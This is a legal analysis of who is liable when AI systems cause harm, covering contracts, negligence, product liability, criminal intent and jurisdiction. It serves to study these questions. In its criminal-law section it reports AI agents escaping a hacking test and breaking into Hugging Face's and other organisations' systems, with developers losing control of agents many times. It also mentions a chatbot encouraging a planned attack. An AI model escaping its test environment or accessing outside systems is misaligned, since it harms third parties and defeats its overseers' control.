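Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August. Legislators cited late technical standards and the slow creation of national supervisory bodies. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, stresses that the amendment did not suspend duties that already applied, including those on general-purpose models.

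| Date of application | Duties |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as harmful manipulation; measures to improve staff's understanding of AI, which the amendment has softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure and labelling under Article 50; most enforcement powers |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before August; bans concerning AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
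| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts |

For the next year, then, the provider of a recruitment agent must disclose that the agent is an AI, but the Act does not require the provider to build in human oversight or manage the agent's risks as a high-risk system. Even after the high-risk rules start to apply, they will cover systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of such systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change.

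The exception for existing systems gives the disagreement about autonomy practical consequences. Suppose a supplier sells a recruitment agent in 2027 that drafts rejection letters for a manager to approve, then removes the approval step in 2028. On a purely structural view, the agent's autonomy has barely changed, because the model and the loop are the same. On a graded view, the agent has become considerably more autonomous, which would make it harder for the supplier to deny that the design had changed significantly.

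## Who pays when an AI breaks a promise or causes harm

When the Dutch shop's agent deletes thousands of order records, the shop still owes its customers the goods they paid for. If it doesn't deliver them, customers can sue for breach of contract, whatever software the shop used. Victims have a harder case if they have no contract with anyone, or if only the AI made the promise they relied on. They must then find a rule that attributes the AI's actions to someone who can pay.

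### Why the AI is never the defendant

Nobody can sue an AI in the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa, the United States or the EU, because none of these places recognises an AI as a legal person. Some American states have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI. Idaho was the first, in 2022, to bar it, along with personhood for animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for an AI. Tennessee's law of April 2026, summarised in FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code.

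*Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an essay on these laws, counts bills in twelve states and finds that many share nearly the same text. Some supporters have religious reasons or worry about children, and others fear that companies will use AI as a shield against lawsuits. The essay replies that existing law can already hold several parties responsible. That seems right for now, because a company gains nothing by claiming its AI is the proper defendant if no court will accept it as one. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently, but this overstates their effect, since a later legislature can repeal them.

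In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several options for dealing with damage caused by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Another option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" in the long run, responsible for making good the damage they caused.

But a robot owns nothing unless somebody gives it money. If its manufacturer had to give it enough to cover every claim, the manufacturer would still be paying. If the manufacturer could give it less, victims would get only what was in the account, and the robot would protect its maker much as a thinly funded subsidiary protects a parent company. The Commission never proposed legal personality for robots, and in October 2020 Parliament itself said, in a resolution on civil liability for AI, that AI systems did not need it.

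### Contracts that no human reviewed

A contract normally requires two parties to express agreement. But when one program buys from another, the people involved may not learn of the deal until the goods arrive. Legislators have therefore had to specify that such a deal is valid and who the parties to it are.

American law covered contracts made by software long before the current kind of AI agent existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute that every state except New York has adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that starts or answers a transaction without review by an individual. The term is misleading because an agent in ordinary law is a person with authority to act for someone else, whereas the drafters' commentary describes an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. Under the act, two electronic agents can make a contract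 even if no individual knew what they were doing. A federal statute of 2000 adds that the contract is valid as long as the law attributes the program's action to the person the contract is supposed to bind.

The model statute covers only some mistakes. A customer who types 100 instead of 10 can undo the order if the seller's program offered no chance to correct the error and the customer reports it promptly. If the seller's program makes the mistake, the seller must mostly rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

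The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. It covers any computer system that can act without requiring human review or intervention, including both vending programs with fixed rules and language models. In the accompanying guide, UNCITRAL (2025) explains that the law refers to a system's "actions" and avoids the word "decision" so as not to suggest that the system has a will of its own.

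Under Article 7 of UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing what a system does. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action. UNCITRAL interprets this as the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The action can be attributed to that person even if they didn't know about the individual steps.

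Suppose a traveller asks a booking site's AI for a hotel room, and the hotel's own AI sells it one for €30 that normally costs €300. The purchase is the traveller's and the sale is the hotel's, although a third company runs the booking software. The hotel can't deny that the sale was its act merely because the price was unexpected. It may still be able to escape the sale under its country's ordinary law of mistake, which the Model Law leaves in place. If the country has also enacted Article 8, which is optional, the traveller can't rely on the sale when the hotel could not reasonably have expected its system to do this and the traveller knew, or ought to have known, that the hotel didn't expect it. A price of €30 might well meet both conditions, but the traveller would take €240 for a discount, so Article 8 would not release the hotel at that price.

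The second condition is hard to apply when booking software processed the price and the traveller never saw it, because software has no knowledge in the legal sense. UNCITRAL's working group discussed a rule for deciding what a person intends or knows when a system acts for them. One suggestion was to infer the person's state of mind from how the system was designed and put into operation. The group left the rule out and trusted judges to find the relevant factors. That was probably prudent in 2023, but if both buyers and sellers use agents, what each person knew or intended will be the main question in any dispute about a wrong price.

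Treating the AI as a tool can also leave its user worse off than employing a person. A hotel might not be bound by a clerk's unauthorised sale at €30 if the buyer had reason to doubt the clerk's authority. A program treated as a tool has no legal authority that it could exceed, so its user bears the risk of everything it does. Article 8 restores some of the protection by preventing a buyer who should have noticed the error from benefiting from it. A country that omits the article can offer the same protection only if its own law of mistake allows it.

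Both articles let the parties agree otherwise, so the wording of standard contracts may matter more than the Model Law. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers such wording, drafted for the European Law Institute with UNCITRAL's collaboration, though the institute has not yet adopted it. Kern (2025) argues that cross-border trade needs further harmonisation. The Model Law leaves much to national law, including who is liable once an action has been attributed, what users must disclose, and whether the traveller can claim against the company that runs the booking software.

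### Moffatt's refund

Most people use a company's AI to get information, not to negotiate. On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died in Ontario, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same site with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline would not pay.

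In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, treated wrong information from the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation, a tort, rather than as a breach of contract. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the information and suffered a loss as a result. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers found all of this proved. He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

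Commentators often cite the decision for rejecting the idea that a chatbot is "a separate legal entity". The phrase was Rivers's description of what the airline's argument implied. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from any of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, which would have excused it for a human clerk's mistake too. The argument was bad whether applied to humans or machines, and it had little to do with autonomy. A committee of California's legislature later quoted a BBC report that attributed the "separate legal entity" phrase to the airline, and treated the case as an example of a company blaming its AI.

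The decision also gives little guidance on how careful a company must be. An employee represented Air Canada, and the airline provided no information about the chatbot and no copy of the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers had only the chatbot's wrong answer to consider. An airline that could show thorough testing, regular checks and a low error rate would have had a better case. The lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), calls the ruling an incremental step from older cases on pre-programmed tools. Other courts are not bound to follow a small-claims tribunal.

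Rivers decided the case in tort instead of contract, but Moffatt received roughly what the airline would have owed if the chatbot's promise had bound it. Damages for misrepresentation should put claimants where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract should give them what the other side promised. Without the chatbot's statement, Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. But Rivers took the bereavement fare to be the market value of the flights and awarded the difference between that and the fare Moffatt paid, C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Article 7 of the Model Law would lead to a similar result, since the airline used the chatbot to deal with customers and Moffatt had no good reason to think it was malfunctioning.

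### Negligence in English law

English courts have decided few cases on AI and liability, so the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce tried to predict how they would rule. This industry-led body, chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, promotes the use of English law for new technology. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, and the taskforce published the final text in July 2026. The barristers consulted experts including Ryan Abbott, who led the DABUS lawyers.

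The taskforce defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, Whittaker (2026), who was a member of the expert group, lists the features the taskforce has in mind: an unpredictable relation between input and output, opaque reasoning, and limited control by the user. The looseness of the definition matters little here, because English courts apply the same law of negligence to careless use of any tool, but it would be dangerous in a regulation.

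Suppose a port uses a program to direct lorries. The program signals a driver to cross a footpath in thick fog, and the lorry breaks a visitor's leg. The driver was going slowly and had no reason to doubt the signal. If a human controller had carelessly given the same signal, the port would have been vicariously liable, even if it had chosen and trained the controller well. The taskforce agrees with Clifford Chance that vicarious liability does not apply to AI. The visitor must therefore prove that a person or company was careless.

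Several parties may be liable to her. The port owes her a duty of care, and would breach it by choosing an unsuitable program or failing to test it. The developer of a narrow application like this one is also likely to be liable if it was careless. If the program runs on a general-purpose model, the model's developer is unlikely to be liable for a use that it could not foresee or that nobody had tested properly. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the taskforce thinks developers are more likely to be liable for what a system does on its own if the system can do more without human input. A developer may also be liable for creating a "source of danger", according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, and may take on a duty of care by continuing to issue updates.

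If all these people took reasonable care, the visitor cannot recover damages in negligence, though she would have won against a port with a careless human controller. This is an accountability gap in negligence law, and it arises within one country. Such gaps are likely to become more common, because it is hard to call a port careless for choosing a program that makes fewer mistakes than human controllers, yet the program will still make some mistakes that would count as careless in a human.

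English law narrows the gap where somebody owes a non-delegable duty, which they can't discharge by handing the work to someone else. An employer has such a duty to provide its staff with a safe system of work. If the program had injured the lorry driver instead of the visitor, the port would probably be liable to him. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that this is so even if the employer was not negligent in allowing the use of AI. Hospitals owe a non-delegable duty to their patients, so a hospital trust can't escape liability by blaming the company that supplied a defective tool. However, the duty is ordinarily to see that the work is done carefully, not to guarantee a good result, so a case in which nobody was careless may still be difficult.

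A claimant normally also has to show that the harm would not have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness, and it can be hard to trace one output of an opaque system to one mistake in its training. The taskforce thinks the courts have ways to deal with this. In asbestos cases, they have let a victim succeed against an employer who materially increased the risk, although nobody could say which employer's dust caused the disease. The final statement also relies on "material contribution", which can make several careless parties liable for a single harm to which each contributed. These rules would help the visitor if both the port and the developer had been careless, but she would still have to prove the carelessness.

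Professionals such as doctors and lawyers may be negligent for using an unsuitable AI model or failing to check its output. As tools improve, they may also be negligent for not using AI when competent colleagues would. The taskforce adds that a claimant's own carelessness can reduce the damages, giving the example of a driver who follows an AI's route despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists.

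For false statements, the English position is close to the Canadian one. A company that presents a chatbot as speaking for it will generally be liable for negligent misrepresentation if it was careless. For defamation, the taskforce changed its approach between the draft and the final text, and now asks whether a defendant "participated in, or authorised" the publication. A company is more likely to have done so if it reviews the output before publishing it, or deploys the AI to make public statements in the course of its business. The second would probably cover Grok's posts on X, which the Hamburg court treated as xAI's own. Reviewing the output makes a company more clearly a publisher, but a company that skips the review will lose several common defences to defamation. A company that deploys AI to publish is likely to be a publisher either way, so it still has good reason to review.

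The taskforce's statement does not bind judges, but they have often cited its earlier ones, on cryptoassets and digital securities, and will probably take this one seriously. The taskforce exists to promote English law, so it was likely to conclude that English law can cope. The statement does not cover deliberate harm, data protection, intellectual property or the use of AI by public authorities. It also leaves out how AI forms contracts, so it does not resolve the case of the €30 hotel room.

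### Autonomy as an excuse

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to every company in the supply chain. The bill borrows the OECD's wording for AI, which may not cover programs that follow hand-written rules, but a defence based on such a program's autonomy would probably fail anyway.

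California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with this argument, and described the bill as a precaution. Technology companies and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that it would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. Under the enacted text, defendants can still present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of others.

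That leaves room for much of the barred argument to return. The port could not tell a Californian court that its program acted on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the signal, citing as evidence that the program chose signals in ways its makers did not specify. *Assembly Bill No. 316* prevents the port from using autonomy as a complete defense by itself, but the visitor must still prove her case, and the act doesn't help her if everyone was careful.

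In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant had proved the defendant's fault and the AI's output had caused the damage, a court could also have presumed that the fault caused the output, as long as the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The proposal would not have made anyone liable without fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

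A visitor injured in Rotterdam must therefore rely on Dutch rules of proof in a negligence claim, and one injured in Hamburg on German rules. The withdrawn proposal would have helped them less than it might seem, because they would still have had to prove that somebody was at fault, which is the hardest step. They can avoid that step only under strict liability.

### When software counts as a product

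Legislators wrote strict liability for defects to cover "products" or "goods". If the port's program is a product, the visitor can sue its developer by showing that the program was defective and that the defect injured her. If it isn't, she has to prove negligence. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) attributes such contrasts to different regulatory philosophies, but here the wording of old statutes explains much of the difference.

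The table compares the law of the EU, the UK, Australia and South Africa.

| Place | Wording on software | The visitor's claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU, revised Product Liability Directive | Names software as a product | Available if the program was defective |
| UK, Consumer Protection Act 1987 | Covers "goods or electricity" and does not mention software | Probably none, unless the program came as part of a machine |
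| Australia, Australian Consumer Law | Names "computer software" among goods | Available if the program had a safety defect |
| South Africa, Consumer Protection Act 2008 | Names software and code encoded on any medium, and licences to use them | Probably none, for a reason unrelated to software |

Unlike the others, the British act does not mention software, and neither did the 1985 EU directive that Parliament passed it to carry out. The taskforce therefore thinks that a robot is a product, including its AI, but that an AI system consisting only of software probably is not. On this view, a visitor hit by a self-steering lorry can claim from its manufacturer without proving fault, but a visitor hit by a human driver following the same software's directions probably can't do the same against the software's developer. Nobody designed that distinction for AI, and it is hard to defend. The Law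 Commission, which advises on law reform, plans to review the act, including its treatment of software.

South Africa has the broadest definition but still offers the visitor little. In 2016 its Supreme Court of Appeal ruled on the case of a cyclist hurt by a low-hanging power line. The judges held that the act's strict liability protected people only as consumers, and the cyclist was not using the power company's electricity at the time. A port visitor is not a consumer of the port's traffic program either, so she would have to sue in negligence. She would have to do the same in England, where strict liability protects bystanders but does not cover the software.

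Definitions also matter when software stays on its developer's servers, as most AI does. Under the recitals of the EU directive, a program is a product however it is supplied, even if users only access it over the internet. South Africa's act treats a business as a supplier of goods if it gives people access to them in the course of a service. The question is less settled in Australia. The Federal Court held in 2016 that games from Steam, the American company Valve's online store, were goods, but customers downloaded those games to their own computers. A chatbot's developer could argue that its customers receive a service but no software.

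Even in the EU, the visitor must show that the program lacked the safety people are entitled to expect. One bad signal does not prove that, and a program safer than any human controller might pass the test. Clifford Chance identified this gap in the European scheme. Under the directive, however, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. In judging safety, the court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after release, so a developer can't disclaim responsibility for what the program learned at the port.

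The EU's new product liability rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, though an update that substantially changes a program can bring it under the new rules. If the developer is outside the EU, the victim can sue the importer or the developer's EU representative. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, so the exemption covers a volunteer who publishes a model but not a company that sells a product built with it.

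No court has yet decided whether EU product liability law treats a chatbot's wrong advice as information or as a defect in the software. In 2021 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a newspaper column that recommended grated horseradish for aching joints. The column told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader injured her ankle. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the revised Product Liability Directive keeps information outside its definition of a product. But a chatbot that gave the same advice would be software, so an injured user could argue that the program itself was defective.

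None of the four statutes would have helped Moffatt. They compensate injury and property damage, and the EU directive adds the loss of data not used for work. A traveller who paid too much for a ticket has only a financial loss, so must sue for misrepresentation or breach of contract.

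## When an offence requires intent and no human intended the act

Jake Moffatt won compensation without having to show that anyone at Air Canada meant to mislead him. For most serious offences, however, a prosecutor must prove a particular state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk). Courts do not recognise such a state of mind in an AI, so the prosecutor must prove that a human had it, and that person may not have known what the AI was doing.

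In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then checked more than 141,000 of its own records, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, and disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during similar tests. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026).

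OpenAI says that it neither told its agents to attack Hugging Face nor foresaw that they would. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" in the published reports, they would read "like a criminal indictment" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). An employee who had done the same would almost certainly face charges, so there is an accountability gap if no one at OpenAI could be prosecuted for what the agents did.

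### Whose state of mind counts

The table compares British and American computer offences with the German one that implements the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems. Germany has a direct interest because OpenAI's agents also got into a German wiki.

| Offence | What a person must intend or know | What recklessness can cover |
|---|---|---|
| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 1 | Intend to get access to a program or data, and know that this access is unauthorised | Nothing |
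| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3 | Know that their act in relation to a computer is unauthorised | Impairing the computer |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, taking information | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Nothing |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, reckless damage | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | The damage |
| German Criminal Code, section 202a | Intend to obtain unauthorised access to protected data by overcoming its security | Nothing, but intent has a wider meaning |

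The OpenAI staff who ran the test intended their agents to break into only the test's own computers. Section 1 of the British act applies only if the access a person intends is unauthorised, and OpenAI can authorise attacks on its own test machines. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) therefore finds that the required intent appears to be missing.

Section 3 looks more promising for a prosecutor because it covers "causing an act to be done", which the law firm HSF Kramer thinks may include using an AI agent. A person can also be guilty if they were only reckless about the harm an act does to a computer, but they must still know that the act is unauthorised. Someone who doesn't know that an agent has reached a stranger's computer doesn't know this, however careless they were about containing the agent.

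The American act has the same structure, which weakens Cohen and colleagues' argument for liability. They think running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards off and a restricted connection to the outside could be reckless. It could, but the provision they rely on punishes reckless damage only when it follows intentional access.

Their two precedents don't remove this difficulty, because in each case a person or company did the relevant act on purpose. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers. He had not meant to do so much damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, the carmaker had sent its customers' cars an update on purpose, though the update was faulty. *Morris* does show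 that a person need not direct each break-in, so it would probably cover someone who released an agent onto the internet to hack whatever it found.

Federal charging policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that defendants knew the facts that made their access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the current statute. In June, before the incidents, President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The order affects which cases prosecutors choose, but not what they have to prove.

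Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know its agents might behave this way. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). After that many incidents, it is very hard to call the next escape unforeseeable. But in 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the federal act's access offences to exclude careless and mistaken access.

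Kajunju's argument fits California's computer crime statute better, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes access to one. In September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a legal nonprofit, filed a civil suit against OpenAI under that statute. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the group also relies on AB 316, California's bar on the autonomy defence. But AB 316 doesn't supply the knowledge that the computer crime statute requires, and knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that one is inside Hugging Face.

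German law may be the easiest to apply to a company with a history of escapes. Section 202a punishes only intentional conduct, but German courts also find intent where a person foresees a possible result and accepts it. A test manager who had seen dozens of escapes, expected another and went ahead regardless might therefore have intended it. A manager who honestly trusted the new safeguards would have been careless at most, which the section does not punish. The prosecutor would also have to show that the manager had obtained access for himself "or another", and a program is not another person. According to its preamble, the directive does not require punishment where someone meets the outward conditions of an offence without criminal intent.

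Countries also differ on whose intent can make a company liable. In Britain, courts generally treat the state of mind of people senior enough to represent a company as the company's own. In the United States, any employee's intent can count if the employee was doing their job and meant partly to benefit the company. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, but it can fine them when a manager commits an offence or fails to supervise staff who do.

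If a junior employee had broken into Hugging Face to improve OpenAI's test results, the employee would be guilty in all three countries. The company could also be guilty in the United States, could be fined in Germany if its supervision was poor, and would probably escape conviction in Britain. When an AI agent does the same thing, these rules don't apply, because each requires an offence committed by a human.

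### Rules that depend on the event

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the source five days later. The delay made no difference under data protection law. The EU and UK versions of the GDPR both define a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the "accidental or unlawful" loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or to access to it. Because the definition includes accidents, it doesn't require a culprit. HSF Kramer explains that the organisation in charge of the data must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, and can add details later.

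The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, similarly requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month, whether or not the incident affects personal data.

Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that victims may have to make decisions with legal consequences before anyone can tell them whether a criminal, a state or a laboratory attacked them. The regulator may also examine the victim's own security. Because the duties fall on the victim, they apply even when there is no human attacker, but they impose nothing on whoever ran the agent.

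The AI Act places a reporting duty on the other side. Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
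- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention intent, so a provider can't avoid reporting one by showing that nobody ordered the act. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Providers may still have other reasons not to report. OpenAI filed a report about the German wiki, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which duty the report was meant to meet, since the agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm. The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed gives providers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It sets no obvious deadline for reporting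 an agent that misbehaves without causing either.

The reporting duty may also depend on the model's status. The Next Web reads it as beginning once a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an unreleased research model. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. A released model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, which makes the duty easier to apply than if only unreleased models had been involved. A duty limited to released models could perversely miss a company's most capable ones, which are often not yet released.

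### Proposals to make people criminally liable

Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. A prosecutor would then examine the decision to run the test, and would not need to find someone who intended the break-in. Much would depend on the meaning of "reckless". In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a company would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. American courts usually call that knowledge. They ordinarily find recklessness where someone consciously ignores a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and OpenAI's decision to switch off some of the filters that block hacking is closer to recklessness. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to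 write down their risk assessment before every such decision, as a defence.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines AI agents that hire people through online labour platforms to carry out parts of a crime. These workers, whom Krook calls taskers, may not know what they are helping with. He would make users and taskers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. He would also make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI's safeguards. He finds punishing the AI itself impractical.

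Krook also shows that the required state of mind can be missing in offences other than hacking. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a chatbot on the Replika app about his plan, and it had replied approvingly. In English law, a person who says a few encouraging words can be an accessory if they meant to encourage the crime. The judge found that the chatbot's replies were part of the reason for the crime but did not consider whether Replika's makers were liable.

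Part of the case against strict liability for users follows from Krook's own premise that they can't predict how an agent will pursue a lawful instruction. If so, the threat of punishment can't make them more careful, although it may make them use agents less. Limiting the offence to commonly known risks answers part of this objection, but a court would then have to decide what the user ought to have known, which is close to asking whether the user was negligent. The proposal is harsher on taskers, because a person who unwittingly carries out someone else's crime is normally innocent, and a courier whom an agent pays to move a parcel usually knows less about the plan than anyone else involved.

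An offence of bypassing safeguards would be easier to justify, because people know when they have done it. But developers deliberately bypass safeguards to test how dangerous their models are. The US Justice Department already avoids prosecuting security researchers who act in good faith, and a sensible legislature would make a similar exception for safety tests. That exception would probably have covered the OpenAI evaluation that prompted the discussion, unless it also required testers to contain the model adequately.

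Strict criminal liability for developers might also discourage disclosure. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's models entered learned of it only because Anthropic searched its own records. A company that faced conviction regardless of fault would have less reason to look. Bailey objects more generally that computer crime statutes are supposed to be neutral about technology. An offence of recklessly releasing any program that can attack computers without further instructions would meet this objection, since it would cover the kind of program in *Morris* as well as AI.

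### What the authorities and the companies did

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said that the company would not take legal action for the time being, but he called for changes to American law. The FBI declined to comment in July, according to Combs (2026) in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*. No criminal charge appears to have followed. In August OpenAI published a 38-page report on the incident, after working with the security company CrowdStrike and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research (MLex, 2026).

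American states have mostly used laws that do not require a hacker's intent. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI under consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*), and a coalition of 15 states demanded answers from the company. Delaware's justice department, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", but his use of the word has no legal effect.

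California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and misleading the public about its testing. Neither claim depends on anyone at OpenAI having intended the attack on Hugging Face, which the state alleges was foreseeable, lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The state wants a court order, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major laboratory faces.

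The EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked for more information. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

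## Which country's law applies, and where a case can drop out

The EU's AI Office can question a company in San Francisco without going to court, but a person who wants compensation from a foreign company usually has to sue. The court must have power over the company, put the claim into a legal category, and use that category to find the applicable law. That law must cover what happened. If the company keeps its money in another country, that country must also agree to enforce the judgment. Definitions can decide the outcome at each step, but so can ordinary facts, such as where the company has a bank account.

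Suppose that in January 2027 a London firm launches an AI agent that sorts people's files, and sells it as a cloud service to consumers in several countries. The agent runs on a Californian developer's model, which the firm reaches over the internet. The firm lets the agent delete files without asking the customer first. In March a customer asks the agent to clear out duplicates, and it permanently deletes her family photographs and letters. A specialist charges €2,000 to reconstruct them. The customer might live in Leipzig, Leeds or Durban.

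### Which court may hear the claim

The customer in Leipzig can sue the London firm in a German court. The EU's rules on jurisdiction, the Brussels Ia Regulation, allow this when a trader directs its business at the consumer's country, even if the trader is outside the EU. A German-language website with prices in euros would be good evidence of that. The same rule applies whether or not the firm sells AI.

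The rule covers only the company she has a contract with. To sue the developer in Germany, she must rely on national rules that let victims sue where the harm occurred, and it is hard to say where the loss of a file occurs. If her photographs were on a server in Ireland, the developer can argue that the harm happened there, while she will say she lost them in Leipzig.

The customer in Leeds can sue the firm in England because it is based there. Before she can add the developer to the case, she must normally persuade a judge that she has a serious claim against it, so a question of definition may arise at that stage. If she relies only on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, and the judge agrees with the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce that stand-alone software is probably not a product, her case against the developer ends before the court examines why the agent deleted the files.

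The customer may be unable to sue in Durban, because South African courts have traditionally taken cases against foreign companies only if the claimant could serve the papers inside the country or the court could attach property there. A firm that sells access over the internet may have no office or property in South Africa. This difficulty has nothing to do with AI, since a London archivist who sorted customers' files by hand would be equally hard to sue in Durban. The customer can sue in London instead, where the firm cannot dispute the court's power to hear her case.

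### What kind of claim it is

The judge then characterises the claim, which means deciding what legal category it falls into. The Leipzig customer can argue that the firm broke its contract, supplied a defective product and failed to protect her personal data. She would be wise to argue all three, because the category affects which country's law applies and how likely a judgment is to be enforced abroad.

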